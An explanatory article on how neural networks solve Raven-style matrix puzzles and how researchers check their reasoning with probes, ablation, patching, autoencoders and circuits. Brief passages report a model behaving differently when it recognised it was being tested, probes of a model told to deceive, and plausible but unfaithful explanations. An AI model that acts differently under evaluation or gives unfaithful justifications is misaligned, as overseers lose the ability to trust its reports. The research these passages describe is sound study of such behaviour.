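# Transparent, Stepwise Abstract Reasoning in Neural Networks and How It Is Evaluated

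## What counts as transparent, stepwise abstract reasoning?

Abstract reasoning is the ability to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to new cases that look different. For example, someone who sees rows of squares that grow from left to right, and then expects a row of dots to darken from left to right, has transferred the idea of "increasing" from size to shade. Psychologists have used picture puzzles to measure this ability in people since the 1930s. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have given the same kind of puzzle to neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, to learn whether a network can find the rule and whether people can follow and check the steps it took to reach its answer.

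A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. When the input is a picture, the list holds the brightness of each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored values, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. The last layer gives the output, for example one score for each possible answer. The numbers produced by the earlier layers are the network's internal states. A training procedure sets the stored values. It compares the output with the correct answer on many examples and adjusts the values slightly each time so that the correct answer scores higher. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, trained networks this way on 1.2 million puzzles, and in their basic set-up the only feedback was which of eight pictures completed the puzzle. Such training rewards right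 answers without requiring the network to hold a rule, let alone one that a person would recognise.

### A matrix puzzle solved by hand

Many of these puzzles descend from Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Raven was a student of Charles Spearman, who believed in one central intellectual ability, called *g*, alongside many specific ones. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), who had access to Raven's personal notes, report in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* that he built his problems around six characteristics of the pictures and ranked their difficulty by intuition and clinical experience. Later editors kept and ordered problems according to how many people got them wrong. The test was therefore developed without a worked-out account of the mental steps a solver needs, which Carpenter and colleagues set out to supply.

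Each problem is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last cell empty, and the solver picks the missing picture from a set of candidates, usually eight. Here is a small example with four candidates.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 white circle | 2 white squares | 3 white triangles |
| Row 2 | 4 grey squares | 1 grey triangle | 5 grey circles |
| Row 3 | 2 black triangles | 2 black circles | ? |

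The candidates are (A) three black squares, (B) four grey squares, (C) four black squares and (D) four black triangles.

The cells vary in number, shape and shade. The numbers in row 1 are 1, 2 and 3, which fit at least three rules: the number goes up by one at each step; every row has a one, a two and a three in some order; or the third number is the sum of the other two. The numbers in row 2 are 4, 1 and 5, which fit only the sum rule. Row 2 starts with squares, which rules out each column keeping its own shape, but both complete rows have one cell of circles, one of squares and one of triangles. Shade stays constant within a row. The missing cell in row 3 therefore has four shapes, because two plus two is four. They are squares, because triangles and circles have already appeared in the row, and black like the rest of the row, so the answer is C.

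This is stepwise reasoning, which means reaching an answer through intermediate results, each of which the next step uses. The answer depends on the sum rule. If that rule were "goes up by one" instead, the answer would be three black squares, candidate A. A reader who doubts the result can check each line against the grid and identify exactly which one is wrong. Each wrong candidate breaks a single rule. Raven's test has similar wrong answers, which Carpenter and colleagues describe as fitting an incomplete set of the rules, so a mistake can reveal which rule the solver missed.

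The shapes in the puzzle also fit another rule, "each row is the row above, moved one place to the left", which leads to squares as well. Carpenter and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the Raven problems. An arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock could be cycling through three fixed directions or turning 120 degrees each time. A correct answer does not always show whether the solver used the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

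People seem to solve these puzzles step by step. Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of twelve students as they talked aloud through 34 problems. The students named one rule at a time, typically with several seconds between rules, and kept looking back and forth between neighbouring cells. Both strong and weak solvers worked this way. They differed mainly in how well they could find the more abstract relations and keep track of many goals at once. The number of rules in a problem accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems.

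### The same answer from a shortcut

A solver can choose C without looking at the grid. Each wrong candidate was made by changing one attribute of the right one, so the right one has the most common value of every attribute. Of the four candidates, three contain four objects, three have black objects and three have squares, and only C has all three of these values.

Networks have exploited this weakness in practice. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) report in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that networks scored almost perfectly on RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 computer-made matrices, when they received only the answer pictures without the grid. When other researchers rebuilt the answer sets to remove the bias, networks of this kind did no better than random guessing. A shortcut, in this sense, is a pattern that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test's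 designers wanted to measure.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is the score on a test, from competence, the general ability that people take the score to show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work on language and argues that comparisons between people and machines need it. A score can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails out of anxiety. Machines' scores can also understate their competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could not reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs, but that may still have shown the relevant ability in the probabilities it gave to the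 possible replies.

A solver can use an unfamiliar method without taking a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a network that adds numbers by a general procedure no human uses. They would credit it with competence at addition, but not a system that looks up memorised sums, because only the general procedure works on new cases. By that standard, the solver who shifts the shapes one place to the left has found a real pattern in the grid, even if the designer intended a different one, while the solver who counts common attributes has learned only how someone made the answer sheet.

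### Why a human test, and what the scores mean

Raven's matrices appealed to machine-learning researchers partly because people's scores on them correlate highly with their scores on other complex reasoning tests, including verbal ones, even though the matrices contain no words. The puzzles can also be generated by computer. Carpenter and colleagues had catalogued the handful of rule types that recur in the test, and Barrett and colleagues used that catalogue to write a program that builds puzzles from combinations of a relation, an object and an attribute, such as a progression in the shade of shapes. Because the program starts from the rule, the experimenter knows which rules a network was trained on and can reserve others for the test.

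The record with people does not carry over by itself. The technical term is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the problem to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the device may well show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and before comparing scores across populations they need what the field calls measurement invariance. In symbols,

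$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y).$$

$X$ stands for the answers to the test, $\xi$ for the underlying ability or trait, $g$ for the group and $F$ for the distribution of answers. The equation requires that two test-takers with the same level of the ability or trait be equally likely to give any particular set of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues make their case with a personality questionnaire, which does not prove that matrix scores fail this condition for networks. But the burden of proving that the condition holds is on anyone who interprets a network's score as they would a human's.

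There is reason to expect failure for the networks of 2018, because they had seen hundreds of thousands of examples built from a small stock of relations and attributes. A person usually meets the matrices with little or no practice and has to apply everyday knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of picture. Barrett and colleagues concluded that their models were solving "a very different problem", and they declined to publish a human baseline because they thought it would mislead. Practice also makes human scores harder to interpret. In their informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the puzzles. A high score is therefore evidence of coping with novelty if it comes from a newcomer, but it might reflect practice if it comes after a million similar puzzles.

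### Where the steps might be

A system is transparent when people can both read its intermediate steps and check them against what it computed. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes systems whose inner workings people can observe and understand from systems that need an explanation after the fact, and warns that such explanations may sound right but miss what led to the output.

Suppose the solver who counted common attributes has to justify choosing C and writes, "The third number is the sum of the first two, so there must be four." This is true of the grid and would convince most readers, but it isn't how the solver chose C. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer, and whether it is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. The paper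 gives the example of a judge who consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's real reasoning, the result may be worse than with any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

Researchers have looked for readable steps in explicit rules or programs, in written text and in a network's internal states. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs, one of which performed like the median student in their sample and the other like one of the best. A person can read the exact steps such a program runs. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, these programs have typically started from a symbolic description of the puzzle, so they leave out the visual processing needed to produce one. Language models, which are networks that produce text, can state a rule or write out their reasoning along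 with an answer. This text is easy to read but, like the solver's false justification, may not describe how the answer was reached. A network's internal states are certainly part of the computation, but they are hard to interpret because they are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One practical test, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the puzzle above, if we change the first cell of row 3 from two black triangles to one and keep the same candidates, an observer who believes the sum explanation will predict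 that the solver switches to A, three black squares. If the solver is actually counting common attributes, it will choose C again, and the failed prediction will show that the explanation is unfaithful.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that a system reasons in steps comes in different strengths, depending on how many rival accounts of its success it can exclude.

Accuracy on new puzzles made the same way as the training puzzles is the weakest evidence of abstract reasoning. It rules out luck and simple memorisation of particular pictures, but models can still score well by using shortcuts, as they did on RAVEN.

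Accuracy is more informative when the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in a stated, controlled way, called a generalisation regime. Barrett and colleagues give the example of training a network on increasing numbers and sizes, then testing it only on increasing shades. Success would suggest that the network had learned something like "increasing" in general, unless it used a shortcut that works equally well for shades and sizes, such as counting common attributes among the answers. Failure can also be interpreted in different ways. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One group of researchers attributed the drop to a lack of general analogical ability. The other group replied that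 a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly for unrelated reasons.

Two solvers who give identical answers may state different rules, so stated rules can distinguish between explanations that scores cannot. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) sorted the rules stated by people and models into those that capture the designer's idea, those that fit the examples in some other way and those that do not fit. But a stated rule is useful evidence only to the extent that it faithfully describes how the solver reached its answer, so ranking it above controlled tests is somewhat doubtful. If a system states the sum rule and then fails the altered puzzle, the failure is better evidence of its reasoning than the stated rule.

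Interventions on internal states test the process most directly. The experimenter changes part of the network's internal state, for example by activation patching (swapping in a state from another input), and observes the effect on the output. Suppose an internal state appears to carry the sum for row 3, which is four. If the network uses that state, replacing it with the corresponding state from a puzzle where the sum is three should change the choice from C to A. Being able to read "four" from the state would not show that the network uses it, since information can be present in a network without influencing anything. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that explain their own answers. A cue may be easy to read from the internal states simply because its words are in the input, so finding it there does not show that it shaped the explanation.

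A successful intervention supports a claim only about the range of cases it was tested on. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an internal state that seems to represent "sameness", and concludes that it represents at best sameness within a limited domain. A state that behaves like a sum for squares and circles may not behave like one for lines, so the experimenter has to repeat the intervention on puzzles that differ from the originals in a controlled way.

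## Why are a network's reasoning steps hard to inspect?

A programmer can check an ordinary program by pausing it and reading its variables, which have names such as "total" or "distance". An experimenter can also pause a neural network and read every number in its internal state, but those numbers have no names, and the way networks learn and compute makes them hard to name.

### What hides the steps

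Training is part of the reason, because it rewards the right answer regardless of the steps used to reach it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal workings, points out that people decide how a network learns but don't control what it learns. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much networks can differ internally when they behave the same way. It studied 30 small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers searched each network for the smallest set of units (single numbers in the internal state) that carried the odd-or-even result. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten networks, its size changed during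 training while the accuracy stayed the same.

Another cause is that networks spread information over many units and use each unit for several purposes. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents, such as "black" or "growing from left to right". The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature a direction in the space of internal states instead of a unit of its own. Two units can hold three features this way:

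- circle = (1, 0)
- black = (−0.5, 0.87)
- growing = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose two units represent three features, and a state of (−0.5, 0.87) means "black". Someone who looks only at the first unit sees −0.5, which could mean "black" or "growing", because that unit responds to shape, shade and change of size. This scheme, called superposition, works only when few features are present at once. If all three are present, their values add up to (0, 0), the same state as when none are. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that units can have mixed meanings even when a network has enough units for all its features.

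Networks also do many things at the same time. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers each contain several "attention heads". Each head copies information from some positions in the text to others, and all the heads in a layer add their results to one shared list of numbers. Carpenter and colleagues' students took the rules one by one, but a network could work out number, shape and shade within a single layer, so there would be no moment when it had finished one rule and not begun the next. Several heads can also work together on one task. He, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, on sentences that required it to name the right one of two people. No single head or pair of heads was enough to carry the answer, whereas exactly one pair was enough in each of five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting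 values.

Finally, two procedures can give the same output on every training case. Suppose a network has to predict the fourth number in a sequence from the first three. One procedure adds the gap between the second and third numbers to the third, and the other adds the first number to the third.

| Sequence | Add the last gap | Add the first number |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
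| 3, 6, 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 9 + 5 = 14 |

In each of the first three sequences, the gap between numbers equals the first number, so both procedures give the same answers and training would reward them equally. Adding a million more sequences of that kind would not distinguish the procedures. The fourth sequence does, but only a tester who suspects the second procedure would think to include it.

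Examining a system's internals can settle questions that its outputs leave open. He, Wu and colleagues built two small noisy systems, one with a loop and one a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response, so no number of tests on those outputs can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. But internal evidence can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms matched its internal states.

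### Four tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from an internal state. To find out whether a puzzle-solving network has worked out the sum for row 3, an experimenter runs it on thousands of puzzles, saves the state of one layer each time and labels each saved state with the correct sum. The probe trains on some of these states, and the experimenter tests it on the rest. The simplest kind computes

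$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the internal state, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted fact, and training sets $w$ and $b$. If the state held no information about the sum, the probe's error would stay high, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains.

A successful probe shows that the information is there and that a simple calculation can extract it, but not that the network's later layers do so. A complicated probe's success shows even less, because the probe might do the addition itself from the numbers in the first two cells. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, either. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes probes that did not train properly, and warns against treating such failures as evidence that a model has not yet decided on an answer.

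*Ablation* means removing part of the internal state and seeing how the output changes. The experimenter can set a unit to zero, or remove just the direction that a probe reads:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Researchers call the second method amnesic probing. To see why it is needed, consider a made-up network that has to choose how many shapes belong in the missing cell. Let $s$ be the correct sum for the row, and let $m$ be the most common number of shapes among the candidate answers, the shortcut described earlier. The network's internal state is the pair $(m+s,\ m-s)$, and its last layer averages the two numbers to get $m$. A probe can recover $s$ by taking half their difference.

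| Sum $s$ | Most common number $m$ | State | Probe reads | Network answers | State without the sum | Network then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 | (4, 4) | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | (7, −1) | 4 | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | (7, 1) | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | (6, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 |

The probe reads the sum correctly in all four puzzles. To remove the sum from the second state, take $w = (1, -1)$. Then $h \cdot w = 8$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2$, so the experimenter subtracts $4w$ and gets (3, 3). After this step, the first and third puzzles have the same state although their sums differ, so no probe could recover the sum. The network's answers don't change, because it never used the sum. If $m$ were always equal to $s$, as the biased answer sets in RAVEN tended to make it, the second and third puzzles would never occur and the network would appear to be adding.

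Setting a whole unit to zero would have been misleading here, because the first unit helps to carry the sum but also carries $m$. In the first puzzle, zeroing this unit changes the answer from 4 to 0, and an experimenter who knew only about the sum might conclude that the network relies on it.

Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model picked the wrong one of about fifty candidates, a probe on its last layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

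A network may still use a piece of information even if ablating a part that carries it leaves the answer unchanged, because a second pathway may carry a copy. When an ablation does change the answer, something in the removed part mattered, but it may not be the fact the experimenter had in mind.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the network on one puzzle and saves the state, then runs it on another, overwrites all or part of the new state with the saved values and lets the calculation continue. In the made-up network, giving the first puzzle the sum from the third changes its state to (7, 1), and the answer stays at 4. Giving it the most common number from the second puzzle changes its state to (7, −1), and the answer becomes 3. Patching can therefore show that changing a particular part of the state is enough to move the answer in a predicted direction. The result covers only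 the layer, position and pairs of inputs that the experimenter chose, and an artificial change can also affect the answer through pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

Researchers can patch many parts in turn to assemble a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. They then test whether the circuit produces the behaviour on its own and whether the behaviour fails without it. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

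Probes, and most patching experiments, require the experimenter to guess in advance what a network represents. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that proposes features of its own. It takes an internal state $h$, turns it into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and uses that list to rebuild the state as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training penalises errors in the rebuilt state and, in the standard version, large values in $z$. Researchers then label each feature, for example as "legal terms", based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. This method is useful for generating hypotheses, but a good reconstruction does not show that the original network uses these features.

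In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial states built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the states. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

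### Why random controls are needed

A network's internal state contains so many numbers that a flexible enough method will find some pattern in it, and removing a large enough part of it will impair the network in some way. A random control shows how much of a result would have appeared anyway.

To check a probe, researchers train another of the same kind on the same inputs with random labels. If this second probe does nearly as well as the one trained on the real fact, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the network represents. To check an ablation, they remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that random labels reveal whether a probe can memorise, while random directions show how much harm comes from the number of directions removed, regardless of which ones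 they are.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a control of the second kind on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. The model judged factual statements as true or false under instructions to deceive, and an existing probe read from its internal state whether each statement was true. The researchers split that state into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, first by how closely they matched the probe's direction and then by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

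The random control helps distinguish a real 6% effect from the damage that removing any features might cause. The comparison suggests that the probe-only features have some influence, though less than the shared ones. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The random features were a weak baseline because removing them hardly changed the model's output, probably because most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given input. Random features as active as the tested ones would make a stricter control.

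Autoencoders also need controls, because the standard scores can't show that an autoencoder has found a network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues trained versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. On real language models, these versions scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be interpreted and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well the features could be used to edit the model's knowledge.

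### A circuit that matches a known algorithm

These methods can work very well when the network is small and researchers know what to look for. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied graph neural networks, which take as input points (nodes) joined by connections (edges). Each layer updates a node's numbers using those of its neighbours. The task was to find the shortest distance from a starting node to the nodes around it.

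The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, solves this problem in repeated steps. The starting node has distance 0 and every other node starts with a very large number. At each step, a node $v$ looks at each neighbour $u$, adds the length $w_{uv}$ of the edge between them to the neighbour's current distance $d_u$, and keeps the smallest result:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min\bigl(d_v,\ \min_{u}\,(d_u + w_{uv})\bigr).$$

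Finding the shortest path through a graph is an example of stepwise reasoning that anyone can check. Suppose the start is connected to node A by an edge of length 2 and to node B by an edge of length 5, and A and B are connected by an edge of length 1. After the first step, A has distance 2 and B has distance 5. In the second step, B's distance drops to 2 + 1 = 3 because the route through A is shorter.

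He, Jenne and colleagues trained a two-layer network, one layer for each step, on a few graphs of up to six nodes. During training, they penalised large connection weights, which pushes unneeded connections towards zero. The network then worked on hundreds of random graphs with up to 200 nodes.

To extract the circuit, they made a corrupted copy of each graph by setting every edge length to zero and swapping the marks for the starting node and the others. For each of the network's 18,240 internal connections, they estimated how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from the corrupted graph instead of the correct one. Actually patching every connection would require a separate run for each, so they used a quick approximation based on the slope of the output error:

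$$\text{score} = (z' - z) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the values sent along the connection for the correct and corrupted graphs, $a$ is the activity of the unit that receives them, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The researchers averaged the scores over nodes and graphs. Starting with the highest-scoring connections, they extended each into a complete path from input to output so that the result could run as a network by itself.

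The circuit they found had just 10 parameters and matched the smallest possible implementation of Bellman-Ford predicted by earlier theoretical work. Running alone, it had a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. With the circuit removed, the error rose above 21,000. This is unusually strong evidence because the circuit is sufficient and necessary, and had been predicted in advance. The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the 10-parameter circuit did not work by itself until about round 3,000. In between, the penalty on large weights kept trimming connections from a much larger working circuit.

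The researchers then trained a network simultaneously to find shortest distances and to decide whether the starting node can reach a given node. The textbook method for reachability is breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start and marks each node it reaches. The network got every reachability question right, but its 11-connection circuit was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford one. To decide reachability, it multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463. The result is positive, meaning "reachable", when the internal value is below about 9. Unreached nodes keep a very large distance, so this usually works.

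He, Jenne and colleagues call this a shortcut that even a large and varied test set could not reveal. It is milder than counting common attributes among candidate answers, since a node with a finite distance really is reachable. Its weakness is the fixed cut-off, because under the network's formula a reachable node would count as unreachable if the edges leading to it were long enough. Someone who has seen the formula knows to test for that.

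Because the researchers knew the target algorithm, they could work out which intermediate results to expect and how small the circuit could be, and then compare the circuit with the algorithm. They had also chosen a network whose layers take a minimum over neighbours, just as Bellman-Ford does. They next studied a single network trained on seven graph algorithms, which had 99,712 connections and gave less reliable answers. They still found circuits that accounted for much of its behaviour and showed that related tasks share connections, but they did not read a complete algorithm from any of them. Most abstract reasoning has no agreed algorithm to compare against, whether researchers are studying attention heads that seem to handle symbols or networks that reason without words.

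### Can people reverse-engineer a large model?

Researchers disagree about how far this kind of success can extend. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field's aim as translating a network's computations into algorithms people can understand. They compare this to recovering the source code of a compiled program, and argue that even a complex network can be broken down into small, meaningful parts. On this view, the remaining difficulties are mostly with method and scale.

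Barez and colleagues describe a split among researchers who want to understand large models. The "ambitious" side, for which they cite a 2025 essay by Leo Gao, wants a complete account of a model's algorithms, because a partial one could miss a hidden way for the model to fail. The "pragmatic" side, represented by Neel Nanda and colleagues, replies that useful work doesn't need a complete account. One of its examples is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a direction in the model's internal state to reduce this recognition and observe how the model then behaved, although they had not explained how the recognition worked.

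He, Wu and colleagues recently made 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, stated in advance how many interventions each test should need, and confirmed 220 of the claims with statistical guarantees. This result is reason for optimism, but the claims concern which parts of a model carry an answer, such as how many attention heads are enough, and don't establish what procedure those parts follow. The results on autoencoders give more reason for doubt. Many researchers hoped autoencoders would identify the features needed for a full description, but they often miss most of the features in artificial data where the true features are known.

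Checking a reasoning step doesn't require the full account of a network that some researchers want. An experimenter can replace the sum inside a puzzle-solving network with a different one and predict the network's new choice without understanding most of how it works. But a partial account can't rule out a second route to the same answer, which the network might use on untested puzzles.

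## What do matrix puzzles show about generalisation in trained networks?

A network that has learned to find the right answers without the intended reasoning will keep succeeding as long as its test puzzles resemble its training puzzles. Experimenters can try to detect this without examining the network's internals by testing it on puzzles that differ from the training set in a known way. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues published a dataset for this purpose, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). The networks they tested are long out of date, but later researchers have adopted PGM's way of separating training puzzles from test puzzles.

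### The design of the 2018 puzzles

Every rule in PGM is a triple of a relation, an object and an attribute. There are five relations:

- Progression: a value increases along a row or column.
- Consistent union: the three pictures share out a fixed set of values in any order, as circles, squares and triangles did in the puzzle solved by hand earlier.
- AND: the third picture has only what the first two have in common.
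- OR: the third picture has everything that appears in either of the first two.
- XOR: the third picture has whatever appears in exactly one of the first two.

The objects are either shapes, which occupy fixed places inside each picture, or lines, which run across the whole picture. The attributes are size, type, colour (always a shade of grey), position and number. Some combinations don't work, such as a progression in line type, which leaves 29 triples, 20 for shapes and 9 for lines. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) points out that a puzzle can lay shapes over lines, but the solver can reason about the two separately.

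To make a puzzle, a program picks one to four triples at random, chooses values that obey them and draws the pictures. The triple (progression, shape, colour), for example, requires the shade of the shapes to increase steadily but doesn't specify which greys appear. If no triple mentions size, the program either gives all the shapes one size or varies their size at random without creating another rule. Such random variation is a distractor, also found in Raven's harder problems, and it forces the solver to work out which differences matter. The best network in the study scored 78.3% on puzzles without distractors and 62.6% on puzzles with them.

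PGM has eight generalisation regimes, each with 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. Validation puzzles are new to the network but obey the same restrictions as the training puzzles.

| Regime | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any triples and values | New puzzles of the same kind |
| Interpolation | Every second shade and size | The shades and sizes in between |
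| Held-out attribute pairs | 16 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | The other 4 pairs |
| Held-out triple pairs | 360 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | At least one of the other 40 |
| Held-out triples | 22 of the 29 triples | At least one of the other 7 |
| Held-out line type | No rule about the type of line | At least one such rule |
| Held-out shape colour | No rule about the colour of shapes | At least one such rule |
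| Extrapolation | The lower half of the shades and sizes | The upper half |

*Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022) notes that the program was never made public. Other researchers could therefore reuse these puzzles but could not easily make new regimes of the same kind.

### A network that compares pairs of pictures

Barrett and colleagues first tested standard image-recognition networks, which did badly even in the neutral regime. A small convolutional network, which scans pictures for local patterns, scored 33.0%. ResNet-50, a much deeper network of the same type, scored 42.0%. Guessing among the eight candidates would score 12.5%. A ResNet-50 given only the answer pictures scored 22.4%, which is a better baseline because it accounts for the information the answers alone contained about which one was correct.

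The researchers then designed the Wild Relation Network, or WReN, in honour of Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the original matrices. It gives each candidate $k$ a score:

$$s_k = f_\phi\Bigl(\sum_{y,z \in X_k} g_\theta(y,z)\Bigr).$$

$X_k$ is the grid of eight given pictures with candidate $k$ in the empty cell. A small convolutional network turns each picture into a list of numbers and attaches a tag for its place in the grid. The function $g_\theta$ takes two of these lists, $y$ and $z$, and produces a third that describes how they relate. WReN adds up the results for all pairs, and $f_\phi$ turns the total into a single score. Both functions are small networks, and training sets their values, $\theta$ and $\phi$. Because a sum has no order, the network could not distinguish rows from columns without the tags. WReN repeats the calculation for all eight candidates and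 picks the one with the highest score.

WReN scored 62.6% on neutral puzzles. Part of its advantage may come from scoring one candidate at a time, but a ResNet that did the same reached only 48.0%, so comparing pairs probably helped too. Scoring candidates separately also prevents the shortcut of counting common attributes, since each candidate's score is independent of the others.

The formula shows which pictures WReN compares, but not what information it extracts from them. An XOR rule involves three pictures, but $g_\theta$ receives only two, so $f_\phi$ has to recover the rule from a sum that mixes every pair in the grid. The network can score an answer without first identifying a rule. Later designers built more of the puzzle's structure into their networks. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's 2022 survey describes several that compare whole rows and columns instead of pairs.

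WReN seems to have made some of its mistakes because it failed to detect differences between pictures. On puzzles with a single rule, it scored 80.1% when the rule was about the number of shapes and 26.4% when the rule was about their size. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network had trouble with small differences in size.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

The network's accuracy varied widely between regimes, as these percentages show.

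| Regime | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Answers only, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 22.4 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 18.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 12.7 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 15.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 11.6 |
| Held-out line type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

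Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across regimes, because the test puzzles may differ in difficulty. Interpolation puzzles, for example, are simpler because they use half as many shades and sizes, and WReN scored higher on them than on neutral puzzles. The drop from validation score to test score is a fairer measure of generalisation.

Apart from the neutral regime, interpolation had the smallest drop, at 14.6 percentage points. It is also the least demanding kind of transfer, because a grey between two greys used in training has pixel values close to those the network was trained on.

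The two regimes with held-out pairs are better evidence of abstraction, because a network that had memorised each combination of triples as a separate kind of puzzle would have failed them. WReN lost about 20 points but stayed well above the answers-only network, so it could to some extent combine rules it had learned in different puzzles.

WReN did much worse when a single rule was new, even though the rule's parts were familiar. For instance, it might have trained on progressions in colour and XOR rules for size, but never on a progression in size. Its 19.0% accuracy on held-out triples may overstate how well it handles new rules, because a test puzzle needs only one new triple, and any familiar triples in it could help to rule out some candidates.

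On the two held-out attributes, WReN did no better than the network that never received the grid. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with people, who could almost certainly apply XOR to the colour of shapes once they could apply it to the colour of lines.

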